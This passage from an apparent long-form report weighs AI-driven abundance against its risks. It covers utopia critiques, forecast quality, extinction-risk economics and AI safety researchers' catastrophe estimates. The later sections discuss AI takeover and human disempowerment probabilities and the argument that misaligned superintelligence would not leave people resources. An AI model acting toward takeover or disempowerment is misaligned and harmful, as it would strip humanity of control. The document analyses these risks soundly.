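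If only experience matters, deep redundancy is not a serious problem, since good enough technology could make everyone feel needed. But if Nozick is right that other things matter too, a person could feel wonderful and still be missing something important.

Some philosophers reply that people refuse because they don't trust the machine, which might break down or fall into the wrong hands. Nozick told his readers to ignore such worries, but they may not be able to. Another reply is that wanting something doesn't make it good for us. People who chase pleasure directly tend to find less of it than people who care about friends and work, so we may have learned to value reality because doing so usually makes us happier.

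A third reply is that people prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing Nozick's story. He asked American students to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to stay in it or leave for their real life. When he told them nothing about the real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent did. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far fewer should have stayed. But about half wanted to leave for a life they knew nothing about, so attachment to the familiar can't be the whole explanation. The study was small, and people are poor judges of what they would do in situations this strange.

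If Nozick was right, his argument counts against using plenty to retreat into simulated lives and AI companions that only seem to love their users. It doesn't count against plenty and health themselves, because someone who beats a friend at chess in a world without poverty has really won, against a real friend.

### Comfortable but disappointing

The journalist Kelsey Piper raises a more practical worry in *What Happens If We Build It and Nobody Dies?* (*The Argument*, 2026). She considers a future in which AI makes the economy a hundred or even a thousand times larger. In the world futurists describe, she writes, "there is not all that much that most of us can look forward to" (quoted in Hanania, *Humans Were Never in Control*, 2026). She thinks AI that powerful should let people build a world they are eager to live in rather than one they are resigned to.

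Richard Hanania, a political commentator who likes Piper's journalism, found the essay annoying and subtitled his reply "Stop demanding the impossible". Nobody planned or voted for the Industrial Revolution, and most people have always had to live with changes they didn't choose, but they have had some control over how those changes turned out. In 1847, after decades of campaigning, Britain limited women and children in textile mills to ten hours of work a day, and later generations won weekends and pensions. Those campaigners also wanted a better version of a change they couldn't stop. They had some leverage because mills needed workers and, later, politicians needed their votes. If AI removes that leverage, Hanania's pessimism about control will be more accurate about the future than about the past.

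Ozy Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, calls a world that is disappointing in this way a blahtopia. It isn't horrible but is "just kind of blah". Brennan borrows one example from the writer Clara Collier, who treats Louis XIV's court at Versailles as a post-scarcity society. The duke of Saint-Simon could see Molière's plays there, but he spent much of his life arguing about rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. In Brennan's other example, people freed from work spend all day scrolling through AI-made videos tailored to be as addictive as possible to each viewer. They have little to talk about because no two of them watch the same things.

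Versailles is weak evidence that plenty makes people petty. The king controlled who got ahead, so courtiers had good reason to care about matters as small as hats. Status was also scarce even there, because it depends on ranking above other people. Other people with private incomes have done better. Charles Darwin never had to earn a living, and he used the time to work out his theory of evolution. Even Saint-Simon, one of the courtiers at Versailles, left memoirs that people still enjoy.

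Brennan's friends say that they would use their freedom to learn quantum physics or stage Greek plays, and that anyone who would rather scroll is to blame for that choice. Brennan answers that these friends are unusually curious and independent, and that a good society should also work for people who aren't. Children are the hardest case. An adult who remembers parties can get bored with scrolling and go to one, but a child brought up by a machine that never disagrees might not learn how to get along with people who disagree with them.

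A person can object to the feeds in the example without deciding for anyone else what a good life is, because the feeds keep users scrolling when the users themselves would rather have spent the time differently. Objecting on those grounds doesn't require telling people that their favourite pastimes are worthless. Brennan, who lives unconventionally and dislikes being judged for it, takes seriously the concern that saying so would be patronising.

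### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Some of the unease about a life of plenty may come from how people describe it. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, a December 2021 essay, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky reports asking several hundred people to rate short descriptions of utopias, some from books and some his own. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He blames three faults that almost any detailed description will have.

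Utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, whereas people form friendships by facing difficulties together and much humour is at someone's expense. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, each of which appeals only to a minority. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so a utopia seems to be missing something.

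Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky grants that each detail sounds like an improvement for most people, but when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. When he reads that the community raises children together and forbids personal thanks, the community starts to remind him of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a comfortable tyranny.

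An accurate description of a good future would suffer from the same three faults. Karnofsky suspects that today's world would have sounded like a nightmare to most people a thousand years ago, though it is probably much better than theirs. A bad first impression is therefore weak evidence that a future would be bad to live in.

The description that did best in Karnofsky's survey promised that people could do whatever they wanted without interfering with others and that everyone could afford whatever they wanted, but it didn't describe daily life. This surprised Karnofsky, because most respondents were on the political left and he had expected them to prefer something less libertarian. A utopia run largely by the government did very badly. But a promise of freedom is hard to picture, so it doesn't move people much, and a more vivid description can put readers off. *Visualizing Utopia* tries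 to avoid both problems by starting with today's world plus a few contained changes and moving gradually to stranger futures.

AI company leaders face the same choice. Amodei wrote in 2024 that a concrete vision does more for discussion than a heavily hedged one, but he avoided uploaded minds and space travel because he thought a "sci-fi" tone makes people take the subject less seriously. Most of his essay is about evils that would end, such as cancer and hunger. Readers of all kinds can agree that ending them would be good, but they have to imagine what an ordinary day would then be like.

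### The political objection to blueprints

An older objection is that aiming for utopia is dangerous. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who fled the Nazis, argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that rebuilding a whole society according to a plan requires a few people to hold great power for a long time. Because any large change hurts someone, they would have to ignore complaints, and so they wouldn't hear about their mistakes. If they changed everything at once, they also couldn't tell which change caused which result. And because reason alone can't settle what the ideal society is, people with different ideals would fight. Popper recommended "piecemeal" reform, finding the worst evils and fixing them one at a time.

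Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, thought that a perfect society was impossible even in principle, because genuine goods conflict. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with equality, and perfect justice sometimes rules out mercy. He warned that anyone who believes in a final solution to all human problems can justify any sacrifice to reach it. As a child in Russia, he had seen the violence that such a belief could lead to.

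Neither argument is an objection to cheap food and cures. Popper gave poverty and disease as examples of what reformers should fight, and in a 1947 lecture he recommended minimum incomes and hospitals. His objection applies to how people might pursue these goals. A company or government that used superintelligence to remake society by its own design would be doing what he feared, with far more power than any twentieth-century dictator had. Amodei shares some of this concern. He has written that it is dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", and he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

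If Berlin is right, abundance wouldn't resolve every conflict between values. Some are really about money, such as whether a health service should pay for hip replacements or cancer drugs, and a rich enough society could pay for both. But parents who want to bring up their children in a strict faith and teachers who want every child to choose freely can't both get their way, however rich their society is.

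Karnofsky doesn't think that imagining utopias is especially dangerous. He points out that people with strong opinions about today's politics can also decide that the end justifies the means, and nobody concludes that we shouldn't have such opinions. This is a fair reply to worries about writing essays on utopia, but a weaker one to worries about concentrating power, because someone who expects perfection to last forever can excuse much greater sacrifices than someone who wants a lower tax rate.

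### Hope without a blueprint

Some recent writers want utopian hope without a utopian plan. Stephen Cave's *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) argues that we must decide how we want AI to transform society, as well as avert apocalypse. Cave, who directs a research centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, draws on the disasters of the twentieth century and proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", in which AI helps establish the conditions for people to flourish. The DeepMind Institute published the essay as a conversation starter, not as Google's official view. Bostrom also thinks people will need to choose a direction at some point. He told The Independent that he hoped they would become "more broad-minded" about what the deep future could hold.

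Describing good futures has practical uses. People who know what they want can work out which laws and institutions would get them there, whereas "not a catastrophe" covers a huge range of worlds, including Brennan's. Constant talk of disaster can also discourage people or even backfire. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky, despite his warnings, had got many people interested in building AI.

In Existential Hope's 2026 podcast episode *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?*, existential risk researcher SJ Beard warns against aiming for a "happy ever after" and suggests that each generation instead try to make the next one wiser and more moral. This is close to Popper's piecemeal reform and to MacAskill's viatopia. It works best when people have time to learn from one step before they take the next, which they may not have if a century of progress takes ten years.

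Nozick offered a different solution in the last part of the book that introduced the experience machine. He listed people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and the film star Elizabeth Taylor, and argued that no single kind of community would be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people could start whatever communities they liked and anyone could leave. Monks, gamblers and followers of *Walden Two* could each have their own town. This directly addresses the second fault Karnofsky identified, and the most popular description in Karnofsky's survey resembled Nozick's framework.

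Abundance would make the framework more realistic, because poor people often can't afford to leave a place they hate. But someone would still have to stop towns from keeping their residents from leaving, and nobody could opt out of that enforcer's authority. If the enforcer is a superintelligence, every town's freedom depends on it. The right to leave also doesn't help children who have never heard of anywhere else. The framework would need some common rules about education, which brings back part of the argument it was meant to avoid.

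### Is loss of purpose a small price?

The obvious reply is that these worries are luxuries while so many people are sick and poor. Around 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, and nearly five million of those who die are children under five. Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty. In *Brave New World*, a character called the Savage claims the right to be unhappy and to catch typhoid. He can reasonably accept illness for himself, but he can't reasonably make that choice for a sick child.

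The evidence on how wealth and work affect people mostly supports this reply. Across 142 countries, average life satisfaction has a correlation of about 0.79 with the logarithm of average income. Richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, so lotteries, which come closer to an experiment, provide better evidence. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players and found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

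Losing a job usually makes people unhappier than the lost pay alone would explain, perhaps partly because others expect them to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no more to do than before. If nobody were expected to work, having no job might hurt much less.

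Oishi and Diener (2014) compared 132 countries and found that people in poor ones were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion explained much of the difference, so poverty itself may not give people purpose. But the study suggests that a society can become more satisfied with life while fewer of its members find their lives meaningful, and surveys that measure only satisfaction would miss this.

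For the most part, people don't have to give up purpose to get the cures, although calling its loss a "price" assumes they do. Someone who accepts vaccines and cheap food can still go for a run instead of taking a pill that replaces exercise. The exceptions are activities that matter because other people need them. A surgeon whose patients would be safer with a machine can't keep operating for her own fulfilment. Competition could also make some choices less free. Parents who want their daughter to learn slowly might agree to have her memory improved if all her classmates had improved theirs.

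The loss of purpose is therefore a weak reason to refuse abundance and cures, but a much stronger reason to care how people would live afterwards. Addictive feeds and lonely childhoods would still be harmful in a world without hunger, though a society that noticed them could do something about them. Medicine that cured depression might also cure the feeling of pointlessness. That would satisfy someone who thinks only experience matters, but not someone who agrees with Nozick, and no experiment can settle which of them is right.

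The objection about control remains the strongest after the comparison. People who found their comfortable lives empty could try a different town, school or law, but only if they still had the power to make such changes.

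## Whether the predictions are forecasts or assumptions

People who want a life of plenty and health can still ask how anyone knows it is coming. The company leaders talk as though they were forecasting it, but several of their best-known statements leave out what a listener would need to check them. This omission matters much more when people use the statements to decide how much danger is worth accepting than when the leaders only want to inspire.

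### Five tests of a forecast

A forecast that other people can use has five parts:

1. a date by which it should have come true
2. an outcome that people can measure, so that those who disagree beforehand can agree afterwards
3. a probability
4. the conditions it depends on
5. a mechanism, meaning an account of how the outcome would come about

Speakers most often leave out the probability, and without it nobody can grade their forecasts. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event never happened, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.36, but a claim that it "could" happen can't be scored. A mechanism gives people a reason to believe or doubt the forecast before the date arrives, though it doesn't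 help with grading.

| Statement | Date | Measurable outcome | Probability | Conditions | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's "compressed 21st century" (2024) | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | Mostly, such as 95% less cancer | None | Powerful AI exists and things go right | Detailed |
| Hassabis on ending disease (2025) | "Maybe" a decade or so | No | None | None | Faster drug design |
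| Musk on optional work (2025) | Perhaps 10–20 years | Partly | None | AI and robots keep improving | Robots do the work |
| "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* (2025) | About 2029 | Partly | None | A pause that solves alignment, then a deal with China | Detailed |

Amodei's essay comes closest to a forecast, but its deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and wrote that on an aggressive schedule the medical results would come 7 to 12 years after the essay, or 2031 to 2036. If cancer still kills millions of people in 2036, he could reply that powerful AI arrived late, because people can disagree about when a system first met every part of his definition. He also called the essay's contents "guesses". He was open to 1,000 years of progress in the decade instead of 50 to 100, and he didn't say how likely either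 figure was.

Asked about the end of disease on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, Hassabis said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not". He explained that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or weeks, but this explanation doesn't cover testing drugs or getting them to patients. By saying "I don't see why not", he also left listeners to identify the obstacles.

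Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that "work will be optional" in perhaps 10 or 20 years. Work is already optional for anyone with enough savings, so checking the prediction requires a number, such as the share of adults who could stop working and keep their standard of living.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario with two endings. In the worse one, AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company pauses, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds safer successors. By 2029 there are cures for many diseases, and poverty is disappearing even in developing countries. The authors worked hard on the mechanism, but they say this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, so citing it as evidence that alignment will succeed is circular.

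### The case that these are promises

Some critics think such statements should not be treated as forecasts. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker describes an ideology of technological salvation, whose followers believe technology can solve every problem and hope to escape ordinary limits, including death. Becker points out that this belief is also very profitable for technology companies.

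In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, and connect these to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers can't test a system that is supposed to do everything against a stated purpose, as they do a bridge or a drug.

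The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that hype helps companies raise money, replace workers and delay regulation. They count warnings of doom as hype, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives their argument some support. Amodei shared his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI with Axios before publication, and the article reports his warning about "almost unimaginable power" while also calling Anthropic's new products the talk of Silicon Valley.

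But if critics treat both praise and warnings as advertising, nothing a company says could count against their theory. Their doubts about the technology have also held up less well than their doubts about its owners. Bender and Hanna portrayed chatbots as machines for producing plausible text, and a year later AI was solving famous problems in mathematics.

The usual reply is that a person's motive for making an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Whether Amodei is right that drugs with large effects need smaller trials doesn't depend on whether he owns shares in an AI company. I. J. Good made much of the same case in 1965, when he had no company to promote.

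The reply works only where there is an argument to examine. When a speaker gives no argument, listeners are relying on the speaker's judgement, so motive matters a great deal. Suppose a chief executive has a 90 per cent chance of predicting the end of disease if it is coming, and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. A listener who thought it 20 per cent likely should raise that estimate only to about 22 per cent after hearing the prediction. The critics' case is therefore strong against Hassabis's and Musk's short remarks but weaker against Amodei's essay, except where the essay depends on his own estimates, such as how much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries.

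Amodei recognized the problem himself. Besides fearing that he would sound like a propagandist, he wrote that spending too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for praising what you own, is bad for the soul. He also argued that talking about risks did more good, because people could greatly change the risks, whereas market forces would probably deliver many of AI's benefits anyway. The video he made for investors two years later is hard to reconcile with these views.

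### The record of promises and doubts

Critics like to quote Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who said in 1954 that the next generation would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". People still dispute whether he meant fission or fusion, but neither has made electricity that cheap. In the same speech, he predicted that famines would end and that people would live far longer as science overcame disease and explained ageing. Famines have become much rarer, and Americans live about nine years longer than they did then, but no treatment stops ageing.

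A closer parallel is the target Andrew von Eschenbach set in 2003, as director of the US National Cancer Institute, of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015. It had a date, a measurable outcome and a mechanism based on new knowledge of genes. Almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, more than in 2003, although the age-adjusted death rate had fallen by about a sixth. Von Eschenbach called it a challenge goal, not a forecast, and goals are often deliberately out of reach. But patients who heard the head of the institute name a year could easily have taken it for a prediction.

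Sceptics have done just as badly. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Solar power is a better example because Rupert Way and colleagues collected the forecasts systematically. Their 2022 paper, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, covers 2,905 projections of solar costs for the 2010s. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none was greater than 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years that comes to 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the average projection.

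A list of famous mistakes shows that well-informed people can be badly wrong in either direction, but it can't show how often bold predictions come true. If half of a thousand such predictions had come true, a writer could still fill a chapter with the failures, or with the successes that doubters had dismissed. To learn that rate, researchers have to collect predictions before they know the results, or at least collect all of them.

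Two studies of AI predictions point in opposite directions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 paper, and more than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. That pattern looks more like habit than evidence, and Musk's "10 or 20 years" nearly fits it. But in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The forecasters gave it 2.3 per cent on average and the AI experts 8.6 per cent, and AI reached that standard in July 2025.

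The speakers' earlier predictions have a mixed record. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Axios reported that by January 2026 it was doing so at Anthropic, though not everywhere. Amodei therefore has some record of being roughly right about software, but no one has a record of predicting how AI will affect death rates.

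### How much risk would plenty be worth?

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits AI might bring. They have to assume those benefits, so any doubt about the utopian predictions also applies to their answers.

The best-known model is by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published in 2024. Suppose that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Jones shows that people should keep using it until

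value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The left side is measured in years of consumption. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and annual consumption is about $40,000 a person, so the left side is now roughly 6. The right side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption to them, and they should stop when it is worth 10.

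How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, which economists call log utility, the value of life rises slowly. People should then continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, so that welfare approaches a ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5, below 6, and they shouldn't start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

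In a second version of the model, all the danger comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. Risk aversion measures how fast extra money loses its appeal, and it equals 1 for log utility.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
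| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two cautious rows, going from fast growth to unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, because a person who already has plenty gains little from more. Doubling the lifespan from 100 to 200 years changes it enormously, because extra years don't lose their value in the model as extra money does, and they directly offset the years people might lose.

A cautious person's decision depends much more on the promise to end disease than on the promise of abundance. Growiec and Prettner report that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 per cent. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 would accept that risk in return for a doubled lifespan, but not for any amount of wealth. It therefore matters a great deal whether the longer life is a forecast or an assumption.

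Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result. They leave out longer lives, assume growth of 30 per cent a year and use a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic. Under these assumptions, people should accept a risk of immediate extinction of no more than 0.28 per cent. With log utility the limit rises to about 45 per cent, but people should still be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk. At 30 per cent growth, they would be back to today's living standards in seven or eight years.

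The 0.28 per cent figure depends on an assumption about the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The published results fit a level about 47,000 times lower than today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year. With the level set that low, people today already have more than 99 per cent of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. If the level were a hundredth of today's consumption, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6 per cent. The broader conclusion, that cautious people should accept little risk for money alone, still holds at the higher level and agrees with Jones.

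### Counting years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses mainly on longer life. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing the operation is also dangerous.

In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and they care only about how many years they can expect to live. Someone with 40 years left should accept any risk of death below

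1 − 40 / (years left if the launch succeeds).

If success would give that person 60 more years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it would give 1,400 years, the limit is 97 per cent. Only the assumed benefit differs between the two cases.

Bostrom gets 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, and dividing 1 by that figure. This would require stopping ageing completely, which nobody knows how to do. The 1,400-year outcome can account for most of the average even if it is unlikely. With a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 90 per cent chance of 60, the average is 194 years and the limit is still 79 per cent.

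The limit also depends on whether people value a distant year as much as a near one. In the right-hand column below, each year is worth 3 per cent less than the one before, a rate Bostrom also uses, and the yearly risk of dying is assumed to stay constant.

| Years left if AI succeeds | Limit if every year counts equally | Limit if later years count less |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 117 (a 33-year-old who will live to 150) | 66% | 30% |
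| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |

Many people would refuse even these gambles. Under the simple formula, someone with 40 years left should be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. Bostrom accepts that few people would take it. Later versions of his model account for this reluctance and for the possibility that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer.

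People also differ in how much they stand to gain relative to what they could lose. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left should accept up to a 67 per cent risk of death, and a person with 60 years left only 25 per cent. A heart patient can decide for himself what risk to take, but launching the AI would impose the same risk on everyone.

### Future generations and the option of waiting

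The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, calls Bostrom's paper "very bad". He thinks the 1,400-year figure makes no sense in context, but his main objection is that the paper gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. He notes that, by that standard, it would be worth making everyone infertile to give each living person one extra second. Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who argues that earlier generations using this reasoning would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

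Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the rest for later work. In the online discussion, he said he wouldn't argue that this was the correct view. Mowshowitz replies that readers were bound to take the paper as a case for speed, and some did. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls arguing for speed in present circumstances "abhorrent", although he is 58 and, by Bostrom's figures, has more to gain from speed than most people.

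Counting future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. If the choice is between AI now and no AI ever, and success would permanently double everyone's lifespan, future generations would gain too. Jones shows that someone who cares equally about all generations could then accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. If AI would bring only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the limit, for example from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with unlimited wealth and a risk aversion of 2.

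People could, however, wait until AI is safer instead of choosing between launching it now and never. A ten-year delay would do little harm to someone born in 2100, who would lose everything if the launch went wrong, but some people alive today would die during the wait. Bostrom therefore looks for the best length of delay, and usually finds it to be a few years at most, unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly, because researchers could learn most from testing the actual system.

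His timing model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, the constant risk that corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is about 0.8 per cent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still far from old age. Suppose a ten-year wait would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, and success would give each living person 1,400 years of life. Launching now gives each person 1,120 expected years. Waiting gives only about 990 if 22 per cent of people die during the wait, as the model implies. If about 8 per cent die, which is closer to the real figure, waiting gives about 1,170 and is the better choice, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

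Waiting would do even less harm if medicine improved in the meantime. Bostrom agrees that delaying superintelligence for 50 years might make sense if people could foresee a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years. He doubts that AI developed before superintelligence will lower death rates quickly, because trials and distribution take time. Yet in his simplest model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, with no time allowed for trials.

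Amodei's prediction of a "compressed century" of progress against disease requires only advanced AI, not superintelligence. If he is right, and people can keep such AI under control, they could get most of the cures first and develop anything more powerful slowly.

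## What AI safety researchers believe

Most AI safety professionals seem to accept that a pure utopia is possible, but they disagree about whether successful alignment would be enough to bring one about. Nobody knows how many of them think a utopia is likely overall. No published survey of them appears to include a direct question about a future with plenty for everyone and no serious disease. Most survey questions have been about catastrophe, so there is far less evidence about what they hope for.

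### Pessimists who think utopia is possible

Some of the people in the field who worry most about AI accept that it could make people much healthier and richer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. The statement first acknowledges that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

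The statement separates AI tools from superintelligence. Someone who signed it could accept much of what Amodei predicts about medicine and still want to stop companies from building anything far beyond human ability. But signatories commit to very little by saying "may". Anyone could sign, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, so the statement isn't a poll of the profession.

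Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give much stronger warnings and reject the utopian case overall, but they accept that advanced AI could create a utopia. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody can choose the goals an AI ends up with, because companies train it rather than design it piece by piece, and that a superintelligence with almost any goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. But Soares is almost certain that the future would be wonderful if AI were successfully aligned with humanity's ideal wishes, and Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 on what would make a utopia fun to live in.

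### How likely they think catastrophe is

The best recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the effort to prevent existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects). In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

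The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. Nine people gave 70 per cent or more.

A 25 per cent chance of catastrophe leaves 75 per cent for all other outcomes, which include not only utopia but also worlds where AI stalls, where it makes a few countries rich and leaves billions poor, or where a catastrophe comes after 2100. Someone who expects a pure utopia in a third of those remaining futures thinks utopia is as likely as catastrophe, at 25 per cent.

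These people may also think a good future is more than 75 per cent likely. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but said this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if what people would want on reflection still shaped it, even with no present-day humans around. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers include the risks from nuclear war and pandemics.

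Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover can also differ widely from estimates of the chance of extinction. In the online discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these figures imply roughly a 9 per cent chance of extinction from a takeover in the next decade, and a much larger chance that people survive a takeover but are no longer in charge.

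### Who was in the room

Several readers of the Summit results objected that the attendees mostly came from one cluster of opinion, centred on the effective altruism movement and a few research offices. One estimated that this cluster accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another named five other groups, including the circle around Yudkowsky's institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. One attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented.

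The objection is good, but it doesn't tell us whether the figures are too high or too low. Yudkowsky's circle and the pause campaigners would probably have raised the average, and academics would probably have lowered it. Every survey of this profession also has a selection problem, because people who think AI poses little danger rarely choose a career in preventing it. Safety professionals would therefore be more worried than other experts even if their work had taught them nothing.

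The most alarming individual estimates have a similar weakness. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more and called even that risk absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

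These estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different periods and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI within ten years, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's estimate has no time frame. None of the four estimates includes a probability for a very good future.

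People with such views have at least predicted AI's abilities well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, whose opinions are fairly common in the safety community. Three-quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This accuracy is a reason to take their timelines seriously, though predicting a test score a year ahead is very different from predicting whether people will keep control of AI.

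### Whether they think alignment would be enough

The Summit survey is better evidence on the conditional claim, although none of its questions were about that claim. Attendees said whether various problems should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Problem | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
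| "Better futures", or making the future go well beyond mere survival | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on people seizing power with AI. This suggests that they don't think obedient AI would guarantee a good future, since obedience could make this danger worse. The organisers report that attendees broadly agreed, in memos written for the meeting, that risks from aligned AI, such as authoritarian rule that nobody can end, deserve far more attention than they get.

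The question was about where extra resources should go, and misaligned AI already gets a large share, so the ratings don't show that attendees thought it was the smaller danger. The slight preference for spending less on it came almost entirely from people who expected AI able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs to arrive after 2032. One critic pointed out that widely read memos had promoted work on human takeover before the meeting, and the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

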